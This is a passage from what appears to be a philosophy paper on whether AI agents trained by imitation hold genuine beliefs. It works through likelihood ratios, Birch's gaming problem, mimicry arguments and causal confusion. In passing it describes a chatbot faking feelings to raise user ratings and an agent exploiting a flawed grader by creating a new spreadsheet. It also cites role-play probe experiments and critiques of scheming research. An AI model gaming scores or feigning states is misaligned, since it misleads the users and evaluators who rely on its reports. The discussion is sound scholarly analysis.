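Whether a perfect score really is a bad sign depends on how common greenwashing is. We can measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the score is if the company is green, divided by how probable it is if the company isn't. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the company is green, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten criteria. A green company meets each one with probability 0.9, and a greenwashing company meets each with probability 0.99. If the criteria are independent, the green company meets all ten about 35% of the time and the greenwasher about 90% of the time. Other companies almost never do. If a share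 $g$ of the companies that aren't green are greenwashing, the likelihood ratio of a perfect score is

$$\frac{0.9^{10}}{g \times 0.99^{10}} \approx \frac{0.39}{g}$$

A perfect score is evidence against a company being green only if $g$, the share of non-green companies that greenwash, is more than about 0.39. If $g$ is only 0.1, a perfect score still multiplies the odds that the company is green by almost four.

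A perfect record is less suspicious in the case of belief. An agent that believes its spreadsheet is in "archive", and wants to edit it, should go there nearly every time, so we wouldn't expect a believer to miss a few of the criteria. If agents without the belief would go there just as reliably, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and the record is not evidence for or against the belief.

### Birch's three assumptions

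In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), Birch bases the gaming problem on three assumptions: behavior does not guarantee a mental state, the system can learn which behaviors people treat as signs of that state, and the system has an incentive to produce them. Training or instructions that favor the behavior count as an incentive, even if the system does not care about them.

An octopus has no way to learn what people find convincing. A spam filter might learn this if its developers trained it on the same text as a chatbot, but they would have no reason to reward it for seeming to have feelings. A chatbot can satisfy all three assumptions. Andrews and Birch point out that its objective might be to maximize user-satisfaction scores, and that users who take it for a sentient companion might give higher scores. Talking about feelings would then serve that objective even if the chatbot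 had no feelings.

They imagine asking a language model for an advertisement for a soldering iron. It replies that it is anxious and miserable, and that its priority is to convince the user that it is sentient. In the book, Birch concedes that a model that kept returning to its own feelings, whatever the prompt, would provide weak evidence of sentience. But Birch thinks the best explanation would be a hidden instruction to convince the user, or another goal that convincing the user would serve, such as prolonging the conversation. Neither explanation requires the system to be sentient.

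*On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a reply to the 2025 paper, agrees that gaming threatens to make behavioral evidence worthless, but is more optimistic that researchers can solve the problem and keep using such evidence. This optimism is more justified when a system has no incentive to convince anyone of anything, as in much of what agents do on computers.

### How mimicry works

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) explain more exactly how copying can weaken evidence. On their account, mimicry involves a model, a mimic and a receiver. The model has a visible feature, S1, that normally indicates a further trait, F, and the receiver treats S1 as a sign of F. The mimic has a visible feature, S2, that resembles S1. This counts as mimicry if the receiver's reaction to the resemblance is a better explanation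 than F of why the mimic has S2.

The argument's main example from nature is the viceroy butterfly. The model is the monarch butterfly, S1 is its wing pattern, and F is its toxicity. The receiver is a predator that avoids monarchs. The viceroy evolved a similar pattern, S2, because predators avoid butterflies that look like monarchs. A predator that knew this could not conclude from the wing pattern that a viceroy was toxic.

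The viceroy's mimicry does not show that it is harmless either. Prudic, Timmermann and colleagues (2019), in *Mimicry in viceroy butterflies is dependent on abundance of the model*, studied viceroys at eight sites in Florida, where they resemble another unpalatable butterfly, the queen. Queens were common in the south, but surveyors hardly ever found them in the north. The northern viceroys contained more defensive chemicals. Mantises learned to avoid them after an average of 4 trials, compared with about 10 for southern viceroys, and attacked them again only after about 15 days, compared with 6. The researchers suggest that northern viceroys may have evolved their own defenses because there were so few queens to protect them. Although viceroys apparently first got their warning pattern through mimicry, some are unpleasant to eat, and we need evidence other than their wings to find out which.

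Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that mimicry undercuts the inference from an AI system's behavior to consciousness, but they don't claim that it shows the system lacks consciousness. Similarly, learning that a clock has stopped at three removes your reason to think that it is three o'clock, but doesn't give you a reason to think that it isn't. To establish that a mimic has the underlying feature F, we would need either direct evidence of F or a reason to think that the mimic could not show the superficial feature S2 without it. They accept that there could be such a reason. For example, if the easiest way to grow a monarch's wing pattern were to produce a toxin, butterflies that copied the pattern would become toxic.

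One of Schwitzgebel and Pober's examples is about knowledge, which is much closer to belief than to sentience. Someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of California, and it answers that the capital is Sacramento. When a person writes this sentence (S1), it reliably indicates that the person knows the capital (F). ChatGPT produces a similar sentence (S2) because its developers modeled its output on human writing, for users who will read it as a statement. They argue that what people wrote explains the output of a model that has had only pretraining. The model's answer would change if people had written something else, even if the capital were the same, but it would not change if only the capital were different.

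This comparison doesn't fully separate the model from a person. Someone who has never been to California knows its capital only from what others have said or written, and would also give the wrong answer if all of those sources were wrong. The more important difference is in how the two learned. Pretraining rewards the model only for matching the text, whereas people have many other reasons to find out whether what they read is true. (Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that their argument weakens as developers reward models for getting things right or reaching goals in the world.)

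### The parity principle

Andrews and Birch consider a robot rat that passes every test a real rat passes, and they deny that this alone would show that it is sentient. Their view conflicts with a parity principle, according to which we should apply the same tests to animals and machines and draw the same conclusions when they perform equally well. Rejecting the principle can seem unfair, because it means accepting a behavior as evidence in an animal but not in a machine.

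Their objection to parity doesn't depend on what the robot is made of. If engineers copied a rat's brain neuron by neuron in software, and the copy showed the same signs of pain as the rat, they think we should take the possibility of pain seriously. Birch says the same about simulated insects that evolve in a virtual world and, after thousands of generations, begin to tend their wounds. These insects would never have met a real one, so they could not have copied the behavior.

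Schwitzgebel and Pober reject a parity principle that would have us judge robots and aliens by the same standard. They argue that if aliens arrived and greeted us, we should assume by default that they were conscious, because otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious when other beings that behave in equally sophisticated ways are not. We should not make that assumption about a robot built to mimic people, because the mimicry would already explain why it greeted us.

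The principle they reject is about what we are justified in believing. They find it highly plausible that if an alien and a robot were alike in everything that matters for consciousness, either both would be conscious or neither would. But a robot's history affects what we can infer from its behavior, even if it doesn't affect whether the robot is conscious. Teleosemantic theories like Millikan's go further and hold that history partly determines what a state represents. Dispositionalists about belief can reject those theories and still accept that a system's training affects how we should interpret its behavior.

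### The argument applied to belief

An argument of the same kind about belief would go as follows:

1. An agent can show a marker of a belief without having the belief.
2. The data used to train language-model agents contain many examples of people showing such markers because they have such beliefs.
3. Because of this training, an agent is about as likely to show the marker without the belief as with it.
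4. A marker that is about as likely without a belief as with it is little or no evidence of the belief.
5. So when an agent trained on these data shows the marker, we have little or no evidence that it has the belief.

Premise 1 is true of sentience on most views. Birch thinks it naive to say that a system must feel pain if it shows every sign on our list, since the signs are not the pain itself. Representationalists can say the same about belief, because they think a belief is an inner state that causes behavior. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) also holds that behavior alone can't settle whether a model's "quasi-beliefs" are genuine beliefs.

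Dispositionalists can accept premise 1 for a single marker, or even a long list of them, but not for the whole pattern of dispositions, which they take to be the belief itself. Copying can still mislead them, because observers see only some of what an agent would do. Training might have produced the dispositions that observers happen to check without producing the rest, as a student might learn the answers to last year's exam and little else about the subject.

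Premise 2 is easier to defend for belief than for sentience. The gaming problem for sentience depends on text about feelings and about which descriptions people find convincing. People act on beliefs in nearly everything they do, so almost any record of purposeful human behavior contains markers of belief, even if nobody in it mentions believing anything. In the AgentNet recordings, for example, when someone opens a folder, it is usually because they think what they need is inside.

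Premise 4 is about evidence in general, so it applies equally to sentience and belief. It is more cautious than Andrews and Birch's claim that a marker loses its evidential value when it is susceptible to gaming. We can know that a system could have gamed a marker without knowing how likely it was to do so. If 95% of agents with a belief would show some marker, and 50% of agents without the belief would also show it, the likelihood ratio is 1.9. The marker is weak evidence, but we shouldn't ignore it.

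Most of the disagreement will be about premise 3. Birch can support it in the case of sentience by pointing out that a chatbot may have an incentive to persuade its users. That point doesn't apply to most of what an agent does when it looks for a file.

### Copying when there is nobody to persuade

When the agent in the moved-file example opens the spreadsheet in "archive", it isn't trying to persuade anyone that it believes the spreadsheet is there, and developers don't reward it for giving that impression. In the book, Birch describes gaming as reproducing markers because people regard them as markers, and opening a file doesn't fit that description.

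An agent that has learned from recordings to search for missing files probably isn't mimicking people in Schwitzgebel and Pober's sense. They give the example of someone who crosses a stream by following another person's route from stone to stone. This person imitates the other but does not mimic them, because the aim is to keep dry and no receiver's reaction explains the resemblance. The agent's search is much the same. Its later message telling the user that it found the spreadsheet in "archive" is closer to mimicry, because the model learned to write such messages from human text and developers intend people to read them. Mimicry is therefore a better reason to doubt an agent's account of what it believes than to doubt what its actions show.

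But an agent can also inherit markers of belief as a by-product of copying. When an annotator in a recording double-clicks on "archive", the annotator's belief about where the file is helps explain the action. Imitation learning trains the agent to match the double-click, whether or not it forms a similar belief. This can happen even if nobody is watching and the agent has no information about how people judge beliefs. Inherited markers count as gaming in a broad sense, since the agent shows them because its training favors them, even if it lacks the belief.

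Inheritance gives premise 3 some support but does not show that it is true. The agent still has to find the right folder. If the user had moved the spreadsheet to "old", the search would have printed that path, and the agent would have opened the file there. Unlike when a model is asked for the capital of California, the same training would have led to a different action because the file was in a different place, so no recording can by itself explain why the agent chose "archive" this time.

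The recordings could still explain the general pattern of searching and then using the result. Schwitzgebel and Pober make a similar point in the 2024 draft of their paper about sentences that don't appear anywhere in a model's training text. We have to describe what the model copied more abstractly, for example as a sensible answer to an absurd question. But the more abstract the description, the more it leaves to explain. An agent can easily copy "Open 'archive'" without knowing where anything is, but "Act appropriately given where the file is" covers so many situations that the agent might need something very like a belief to do it reliably. Schwitzgebel and Pober similarly say that the obvious way to act reliably as if you have a long-term memory is to have one.

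Persuasion and inheritance also have different implications for testing. A system with an incentive to persuade us has an incentive to pass any test it recognizes as a test, so adding tests may not help. An agent that has only inherited certain patterns has no such incentive. It will act like a believer where those patterns happen to match what a believer would do, and we can look for situations where they don't. The request to delete "archive" may be one. Agents have learned from so many recordings and so much text that it may be hard to find a situation none of their patterns cover. But this difficulty depends on what the data contain, which researchers can investigate without having to outwit the agent.

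### Deception, leaked tests and flawed rewards

Gaming is easy to confuse with deliberate deception. To deceive a user about where a spreadsheet is, an agent would need some idea of what the user thinks and a goal of changing it. A skeptic who explained the agent's behavior as deception would therefore concede that it has beliefs, although different ones from those it appears to have. The gaming problem raises a more basic doubt, about whether the agent has any beliefs at all.

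Test questions can also leak into training data. If developers had trained an agent on this task, with the spreadsheet in "archive", it might go there because it had memorized the answer. Researchers could rule out memorization by renaming the folder, but they could not rule out gaming that way, because an agent with the habit of reusing paths would still find the file. Andrews and Birch expected both problems to affect their soldering-iron example. They predicted that their essay would soon enter the training data of some language models, so a model might repeat the imagined complaint word for word. But even a model never trained on the essay could write something similar by drawing on other writing about people's feelings.

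In task-success training, an agent may exploit a flawed reward. Suppose the program that scores the moved-file task only checks whether "reports" contains a spreadsheet with October's figures. The agent could create a new spreadsheet there and get full marks without touching the one the user cares about. This differs from gaming because the score misleads us about whether the agent did the task, while gaming misleads us about whether it has a mental state. An agent can do the task properly without giving us good evidence that it believed anything. An agent that exploits the scoring program might do so because it believes the program checks only "reports", or just because similar shortcuts have earned it rewards before.

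## Whether an agent's training history cancels what its actions show

When we apply the gaming problem to belief, the argument depends mostly on how often an agent without a belief would act as if it had one. Statements of the problem often leave out this rate. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), says that markers of mental properties are so abundant in the training data that we can no longer rely on them. But abundance weakens a marker only to the extent that it makes agents without the mental property more likely to show it.

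### What copying does to the numbers

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent will come to believe that the spreadsheet is in "archive" when it reads the search results. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) An agent with the belief opens the file there with probability 0.8, since even a believer can mistype a path. If an agent without the belief would do so with a probability of only 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 8. Once we see the agent open the file, the probability that it has the belief rises from 20% to

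$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{(0.2 \times 0.8) + (0.8 \times 0.1)} = \frac{0.16}{0.24} \approx 67\%$$

Now suppose we learn that developers trained the agent on thousands of recordings in which people search for a file and then open it wherever the search found it. We decide that an agent without the belief would do the same with probability 0.7. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and the probability of belief becomes

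$$\frac{0.16}{0.16 + (0.8 \times 0.7)} = \frac{0.16}{0.72} \approx 22\%$$

The agent takes the same action in both cases, but in the second it should hardly change our estimate of whether the agent has the belief. A failure to act is also weaker evidence in the second case. If the agent doesn't open the file, the probability of belief falls from 20% to about 5% on the first set of numbers, but only to about 14% on the second.

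When a marker is this weak, our conclusion depends mostly on what we thought beforehand. Someone who starts at 60% rather than 20% will end at 63%, so two people who disagreed before the test will still disagree after it. The figure of 0.7 is also hard to check, because we would need agents that we know lack the belief.

### Five markers from one source

Collecting more markers might make up for the weakness of each one. Suppose that, besides opening the file, the agent stops looking in "reports", tells the user the new path, saves its changes in "archive", and goes back there the next time it needs the file. If these five markers were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 8, the combined ratio would be $8^5 = 32{,}768$, and we could be almost certain that the agent had the belief.

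Even weak markers add up if they are independent. If each had a likelihood ratio of 1.14, five of them would raise the probability from 20% to about 33%, and 27 would raise it to 90%. But these five markers are unlikely to be independent in an agent that has copied people. A person who finds a moved file usually does all five things, so an agent that has learned the whole routine will do them all too.

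To see what this does to the evidence, suppose that six in seven agents without the belief have copied the whole routine, and that these copiers show each marker with probability 0.8, just as believers do. The remaining agents without the belief show each marker with probability 0.1. On average, an agent without the belief still shows any one marker with probability 0.7, as before. But the likelihood ratio for all five together is

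$$\frac{0.8^5}{\frac{6}{7} \times 0.8^5 + \frac{1}{7} \times 0.1^5} \approx 1.17$$

One marker raises the probability of belief to 22.2%, and five raise it only to 22.6%. The first marker is already strong evidence against the possibility that the agent is neither a believer nor a copier. The other four don't help distinguish a believer from a copier, and adding more of the same kind wouldn't either.

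Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives an example of a performance that comes entirely from an outside source. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, playing black in one game and white in the other, by copying each grandmaster's moves into the game against the other. His twentieth brilliant move is no better evidence of his ability than his first, because all of the moves come from the grandmasters. To find out whether he can play, we would have to give him a game with nobody to copy.

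Similarly, a single marker that copiers rarely show would be stronger evidence than the other five combined. Suppose the user asks the agent to delete "archive", and the agent moves the spreadsheet out first. If believers have a 0.8 probability of doing this, and agents without the belief, including copiers, have a 0.1 probability, the probability of belief rises from 22.6% to 70%.

### When a causal history debunks an explanation

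Some philosophers argue that if we know how a language model came to behave as it does, we no longer have a reason to explain its behavior by mental states. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, distinguish two forms of this argument. According to a superfluity argument, the model's history or workings already explain the behavior, so we don't need mental states to explain it. According to an exclusion argument, the model's history or makeup rules out mental states as even a possible explanation. Their example of an exclusion argument comes from Emily Bender and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that a language model's text can't express an intention to communicate, partly because the model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

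A superfluity argument works only if accepting the debunking explanation means rejecting the mental one. The debunking explanation must also be better, for example because it is simpler.

Grzankowski and colleagues think that these conditions are harder to meet than people often assume. We can explain why someone reached for a glass by describing their neurons or by saying that they were thirsty, and most people accept both explanations. Similarly, saying that a model multiplies matrices doesn't obviously conflict with saying that it has beliefs. Neither does saying that developers trained it to predict the next word, because that task includes many others. To continue "2 + 2 =", the model has to do arithmetic, and to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", it has to draw an inference. It might have learned to reason because reasoning helps it predict.

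They accept that some explanations do compete. If a model says it feels pain, its training on human descriptions of feelings plausibly explains the report completely, and so competes with the claim that the model is conscious.

Training explains how the agent acquired whatever now produces its commands, and what it acquired might be an ability to form beliefs about where files are. The agent could then have opened the file in "archive" both because it had learned to copy people and because it believed the file was there, just as a driver may brake both because of what an instructor taught them and because they believe the light is red. This is a problem for the belief version of a superfluity argument, in which the agent's training makes it unnecessary to suppose that it believed anything. The explanation that competes with belief is that the agent habitually reuses whatever path a search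 prints, because this is a different account of what is producing the command now.

The habit is a simpler explanation of a single command, but simplicity decides between explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. Grzankowski and colleagues object that explanations based on training are often uninformative. We can say that a model does anything it does because it was trained on human data, but this doesn't tell us what it will do next. The habit explanation does predict that the agent will delete "archive" with the spreadsheet still inside. But this prediction comes from a hypothesis about what the agent learned, and the same training history is compatible with the hypothesis that it learned to form beliefs.

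An explanation based on habits also becomes less simple as it needs more of them. We could suppose that an agent has a separate habit for each thing a believer would do about the spreadsheet, but a single state that tracks the file's location would explain all of these actions.

### Copying that works by producing beliefs

If copying can produce beliefs, the fact that an agent learned by copying doesn't show that it lacks a belief. But the gaming problem requires only that copying make agents without the belief likely to show the marker, so it can arise even if copying gives other agents the belief. An actor who says on stage that it is raining may believe it, but the line is no evidence of this, because the actor would have said it anyway.

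To treat an agent's success as evidence of belief again, we would need the stronger claim that copying usually works by producing beliefs. Suppose developers train 100 agents on the same recordings, and 80 of them learn to find moved files. If 60 of the 80 do it by forming beliefs about where files are, and 20 do it by habit, an agent that finds the file has a 75% chance of having the belief. If only 10 form beliefs and 70 rely on habit, the chance is 12.5%, even though the success rate is still 80%.

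Most of the difference between 75% and 12.5% comes from how the training works, since before the test the chance that a given agent had the belief was already 60% in one case and 10% in the other. An agent's history can therefore be evidence for belief as well as against it. If researchers found that agents can learn to copy this behavior only by keeping track of where files are, the fact that an agent had learned to copy it would be a good reason to think it has something like a belief.

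### Could an agent's history rule out belief?

An exclusion argument against belief would have to show that training of a certain kind can't produce beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues identify two difficulties with such arguments. First, it is hard to show that a model lacks the relevant feature. In reply to Bender and colleagues, they point out that a model may learn to represent people's mental states because doing so helps it predict what people write or which answers they prefer. Second, researchers don't agree on what mental states require. For example, they dispute whether only a being with a body can have experiences.

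In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) argues that simple chatbots lack an ability central to belief in its fullest sense, because they can't check what they say against external reality and revise it. This objection concerns what a system can do now, not how it learned to do it. Shanahan says that it becomes more legitimate to talk literally of a system's beliefs as the system gains ways to consult the world. The agent in the moved-file example has such a way, since it looks in "reports", finds that the spreadsheet isn't there and searches elsewhere. Shanahan's reason for caution is therefore weaker for an agent than for a chatbot, even if both began with the same training on text.

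### People also learn by imitation

One objection is that if a history of copying cancels the evidence that an agent has beliefs, it should do the same for people. People learn a great deal by copying each other, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point against the view that language models are just "stochastic parrots". They argue that if systems that learn from patterns couldn't understand anything, humans might not either, since much of human cognition also involves recognizing patterns.

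Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that children learn language partly by imitation but not mainly by mimicry. If you say "blicket" in front of an unfamiliar object and a child repeats the word, the child does so partly because they understand that it refers to the object. When children cry, demand food or insist on "no", they express their own unhappiness, desire or reluctance. Children do sometimes mimic adults, as when a child grabs a pretend briefcase and announces that they will be late for work, but they don't normally use language this way. Alex, a grey parrot that Pepperberg studied, said "four corner paper" when he was shown square pieces of paper. Schwitzgebel and Pober count this as a genuine signal too, even though he used the same abilities that parrots use for mimicry.

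The contrast works well for a chatbot trained only on text, but less well for agents trained on recordings. Imitation learning pairs each action with what was on the screen at the time. The agent learns to double-click on "archive" when the search results show that the file is there, much as the child learns to say "blicket" when there is a blicket. But the explanation of the child's behavior also relies on what the child understands, and we are trying to find out whether an agent understands anything comparable.

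A better reply to the objection is that we were already confident that people have beliefs, and that confidence never depended on any one marker. Each of us has beliefs, and other people have brains like ours and live in much the same way. If we start out 99% sure that someone has a belief, a marker with a likelihood ratio of 1.14 leaves us 99.1% sure, so its weakness makes little difference. We don't have this kind of background evidence about agents, so we have to rely much more on markers.

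When we are unsure whether a person holds a particular belief, we do discount their behavior as evidence of it if we know they are copying. Block gives the example of someone who understands only English but has memorized a set of replies in Chinese. If one of the replies means "the file is in the archive", saying it is no evidence that the speaker believes this. The same goes for a new employee who opens "archive" because a colleague has written down which icons to click. In both cases we doubt that the person has the belief their behavior would normally indicate, but not that they have beliefs at all.

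People learn by copying and still have beliefs, so learning by copying doesn't rule out having beliefs. But even in people, we don't treat copied behavior as good evidence of a particular belief, so the comparison doesn't show that it is good evidence in AI agents.

### What is at stake on each account of belief

For a dispositionalist, believing that the spreadsheet is in "archive" is partly being disposed to open it there. An agent with this disposition has that part of the belief, however it acquired the disposition, including by copying. Gaming threatens only the inference from how the agent behaves in situations we have tested to how it would behave in others.

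This changes how a dispositionalist should read the calculation with five markers. That calculation included copiers that match believers on every marker tested but have no beliefs. A dispositionalist who doesn't make conscious experience part of belief can accept that such copiers exist only if the copiers would behave differently from believers in some untested situation.

For a representationalist, gaming makes behavior less useful as evidence of an inner cause, so researchers may have to look for that cause inside the agent. But if an agent has a state that represents where the file is, and the state has the right effects on what the agent does, it doesn't matter that the agent acquired it by copying. Grzankowski and colleagues call a state that meets Fodor's conditions an "F-belief". They accept that human beliefs may involve more, such as self-awareness or emotion, but think an F-belief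 would still be a genuine mental state.

On some accounts, a state's history helps determine what it represents, so gaming may mean that an agent lacks the belief its actions suggest. Suppose two agents have identical networks, but training selected a state in one for predicting clicks and the same state in the other for finding files. On a teleosemantic account, perhaps only the second agent believes that the spreadsheet is in "archive". We couldn't discover this by testing the agents further or examining their networks, because the results would be the same for both.

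Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of Davidson formed by chance, is a more extreme case. On some of these accounts, Swampman has no mind, because his states have no history that could give them a function. Schwitzgebel and Pober take no position on this, and the gaming problem doesn't require one.

An argument that an agent has no beliefs because of its history is an exclusion argument and faces the same difficulties as other exclusion arguments. Its defenders would have to show that this account of content is correct and that the agent's training selected for predicting clicks rather than for tracking files. The two kinds of selection may be hard to separate, because many agents are trained in both ways and a state may result partly from each.

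### The perfect actor

The hardest case for behavioral evidence is a perfect actor. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar case in 1963 against behaviorists, who wanted to define mental states by outward behavior. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam imagined people who suppress all signs of pain by a great effort of will because they think it important to hide it. We can also imagine the reverse, a pretender who behaves exactly as if in pain but feels none. Block attributes the pretender's behavior to an overwhelming desire to seem in pain. If such a person is possible, no amount of pain behavior can prove that someone is in pain.

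Belief is harder to fake perfectly. A person could pretend to believe that the spreadsheet is in "archive", but to do it well they would need many other beliefs, because they would have to work out what a believer would do in each new situation and remember what they had already done. A human actor can therefore fake a particular belief, but can't fake being someone who has beliefs. Block similarly notes that anything that could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would apparently have to be intelligent.

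He then describes a machine that seems to manage it. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that someone could type in an hour. Whenever the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that the cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers.

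Nobody could build this machine. If a user could make any of 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, there would be $10^{60}$ sequences of remarks to prepare for, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A real agent can't have stored a response to every situation. But it could have learned suitable responses to the few hundred situations that a typical set of tests covers, so a smaller version of the problem is realistic.

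A dispositionalist might deny that a perfect actor is really acting. An article from the Royal Institute of Philosophy makes this point about zombies, imaginary beings physically just like us but without conscious experience. On this view, a pretense that never ended would be "a way of life in its own right". This is more convincing for belief than for pain. If an agent would treat the spreadsheet as being in "archive" whatever happened, it is hard to say what it would be pretending about. A representationalist can still reply that what matters is the cause of the behavior, and that the lookup machine behaves well for the wrong reason.

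*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which criticizes research on scheming by AI systems, points out that an actor can play a gangster convincingly, and even improvise new scenes, without sharing the character's beliefs or behaving like a gangster off stage. The same may be true of a language model that plays a part.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this by having models play historical figures such as Darwin. They collected false claims that people accepted at the time, such as that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They trained a model from Meta's Llama family on 300 questions and answers in each character's voice, and its answers fitted the character's identity 98% of the time. But when they had the model assert one of the character's false beliefs and then asked whether it was sure, it defended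 the claim only 14% of the time. It often took the claim back while still speaking as the character.

A more thorough method also trained the model on descriptions of itself written in character, after which it defended such claims 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues also used a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true or false. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the lighter training raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, and the more thorough training raised them by about 0.12. So the probe still rated the claims as mostly false, even when the model usually defended them. However, the probe may be detecting how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model believes it.

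The lightly trained models were far from perfect actors, since one skeptical question usually made them give up the claim. The thoroughly trained models are harder to judge. They acted much more like believers, and there was some sign of a change inside them too, but we can't infer the size of that change from how often they defended a claim. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on bad medical advice, which made it endorse harmful falsehoods on other subjects. It defended false claims 56% of the time, slightly less often than the thoroughly trained models did, but its probe scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The two experiments used different claims, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that similar behavior can accompany quite different changes inside a model.

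When a person plays a role, we can explain what the character does by what the player believes and wants. In an example from *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen in a game with Callum. Callum can explain the Queen's behavior by saying that Roberta wants to keep the game going and has beliefs about how the Queen would act. An interpretationist therefore doesn't need to suppose that the Queen has beliefs of her own.

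This explanation works only if there is a player whose beliefs differ from the character's. The Darwin experiment provides some evidence of this, since the model apparently went on representing the aether as false while saying that it exists. It is less clear who the player would be when an agent looks for a spreadsheet. The agent isn't playing a character who thinks the file is in "archive" while some other part of it thinks the file is in "reports". If no other set of beliefs explains what the agent does, an interpretationist has no reason to treat the search as a performance.

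A performance also has to achieve less than a real task does. An actor playing a clerk can "find" a letter that a stagehand has put in the right drawer, but an agent has to find the actual file. Shanahan says that when an agent carries out plans for a user by sending real emails and buying real things, little distinguishes role play from the real thing, although he denies that such an agent has needs or desires of its own. But an agent can also find the file just by copying the path from a search result, so success at a real task doesn't settle whether the agent has the belief.

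## What an agent learns by copying human actions

An agent can reach a moved spreadsheet by reusing a printed file path or by keeping track of where the file is. Imitation learning requires only that the agent give a high probability to whatever the demonstrator did next, so the agent could learn either method, depending on what helps it make that prediction.

### What imitation training measures

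Imitation learning, also called behavioral cloning, trains an agent by lowering its average loss over the steps of a recording of human actions. The loss at each step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the demonstrator's actual action, based on the recording up to that point. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.5 gives about 0.69.

What the demonstrator did depended partly on what the demonstrator believed, and the recording doesn't show that. If $h$ is the record so far and $b$ is something the demonstrator might believe, the best possible prediction of an action $a$ is

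$$P(a \mid h) = \sum_b P(b \mid h)\, P(a \mid b, h)$$

Suppose that, given the record, there is an 80% chance that a person thinks the spreadsheet is in "archive" and a 20% chance that they think it is in "reports". If people open the folder they have in mind 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time, the best probability for the agent to assign to the person opening "archive" is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.77$. The agent would have the same loss whether it got this figure by working out what the person probably believes or by learning that people open "archive" about 77% of the time when the screen looks like this.

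Training can favor one method over the other only on recordings where the two give different probabilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the search prints one path in 95% of recordings, and in the other 5% it also prints the path of an old backup, which the person ignores. An agent that tracks which file is current gives the person's choice a probability of 0.95 every time, for an average loss of 0.051. An agent that reuses any printed path also gives that choice 0.95 when there is one path, but only 0.5 when there are two, so its average loss is 0.083. Training therefore favors tracking, but only weakly, and an extra habit such as "open the path with the latest date" could remove the difference.

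### Braking because the brake light is on

An agent can match recorded human actions almost perfectly while relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) calls this causal confusion and illustrates it with two identical networks that learn to drive from recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network can predict most braking from the light without looking for pedestrians. The cue fails when the network drives the car itself, because the light stays off until the network brakes. The first network therefore drives worse than the second, despite having more information.

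De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They showed some agents the previous action, in the Atari games by printing a symbol for it on the screen. All the agents learned to predict the expert's actions in held-out recordings with almost no error. But when the agents had to act for themselves, those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the agents that saw the previous action predicted the held-out actions better than the others but still scored lower.

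An earlier study in the video game Grand Theft Auto V shows the same pattern. A driving agent that received the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

If we replayed recordings through the network that relies on the brake light, it would brake whenever someone stepped into the road, and we might conclude that it believed someone was there. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. To find it, we would have to let the network drive or show it a pedestrian with the brake light off. Computer-use recordings contain similar clues, such as the resting mouse pointer that Wang and colleagues kept out of their screenshots.

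The solution in the 2019 paper was to train a network that could work from any subset of its inputs. The right subset was then found by asking an expert about situations where different subsets led to different actions, or by letting the network act on different subsets and comparing the scores. Later researchers found the problem in other forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes agents that see their recent history and learn to repeat their last action. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), recent robot models tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It also cites an earlier paper that attributes such failures to the agent's actions changing what it sees next, rather than to confusion about causes. Whichever explanation is right, each case has so far needed its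 own fix, unless developers pay an expert to correct the agent as it learns.

### Treating a guess as knowledge

Copying can also go wrong when the demonstrator knows something that the copier doesn't. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call the result self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). They imagine a fast-food chatbot that has no access to the menu, says that it includes cheeseburgers, and then treats its own statement as evidence that it does.

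Their main example uses two boxes, one of which holds a prize, and an expert who always opens the right one. We can modify this example by using a key and a less reliable demonstrator. The key is equally likely to be in either box, and the demonstrator knows where it is but opens the correct box 90% of the time. The recordings show which box the demonstrator opened and what was inside, but not how the demonstrator knew where the key was.

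Someone watching who sees the demonstrator reach for box 1 should become 90% confident that the key is there:

$$P(\text{key in 1} \mid \text{picks 1}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

A copier has reason to learn this relation, because it helps to predict what the demonstrator finds. Now the copier has to choose for itself, without knowing where the key is. Demonstrators opened each box half the time, so it picks at random. Suppose it picks box 1. This choice goes into the record, where it looks just like a demonstrator's choice, and the copier becomes 90% confident that the key is in box 1. It would have become equally confident about box 2 if it had picked that. But a random pick is as likely when the key is in box 1 as when it is in box 2, so the copier's confidence should not have changed:

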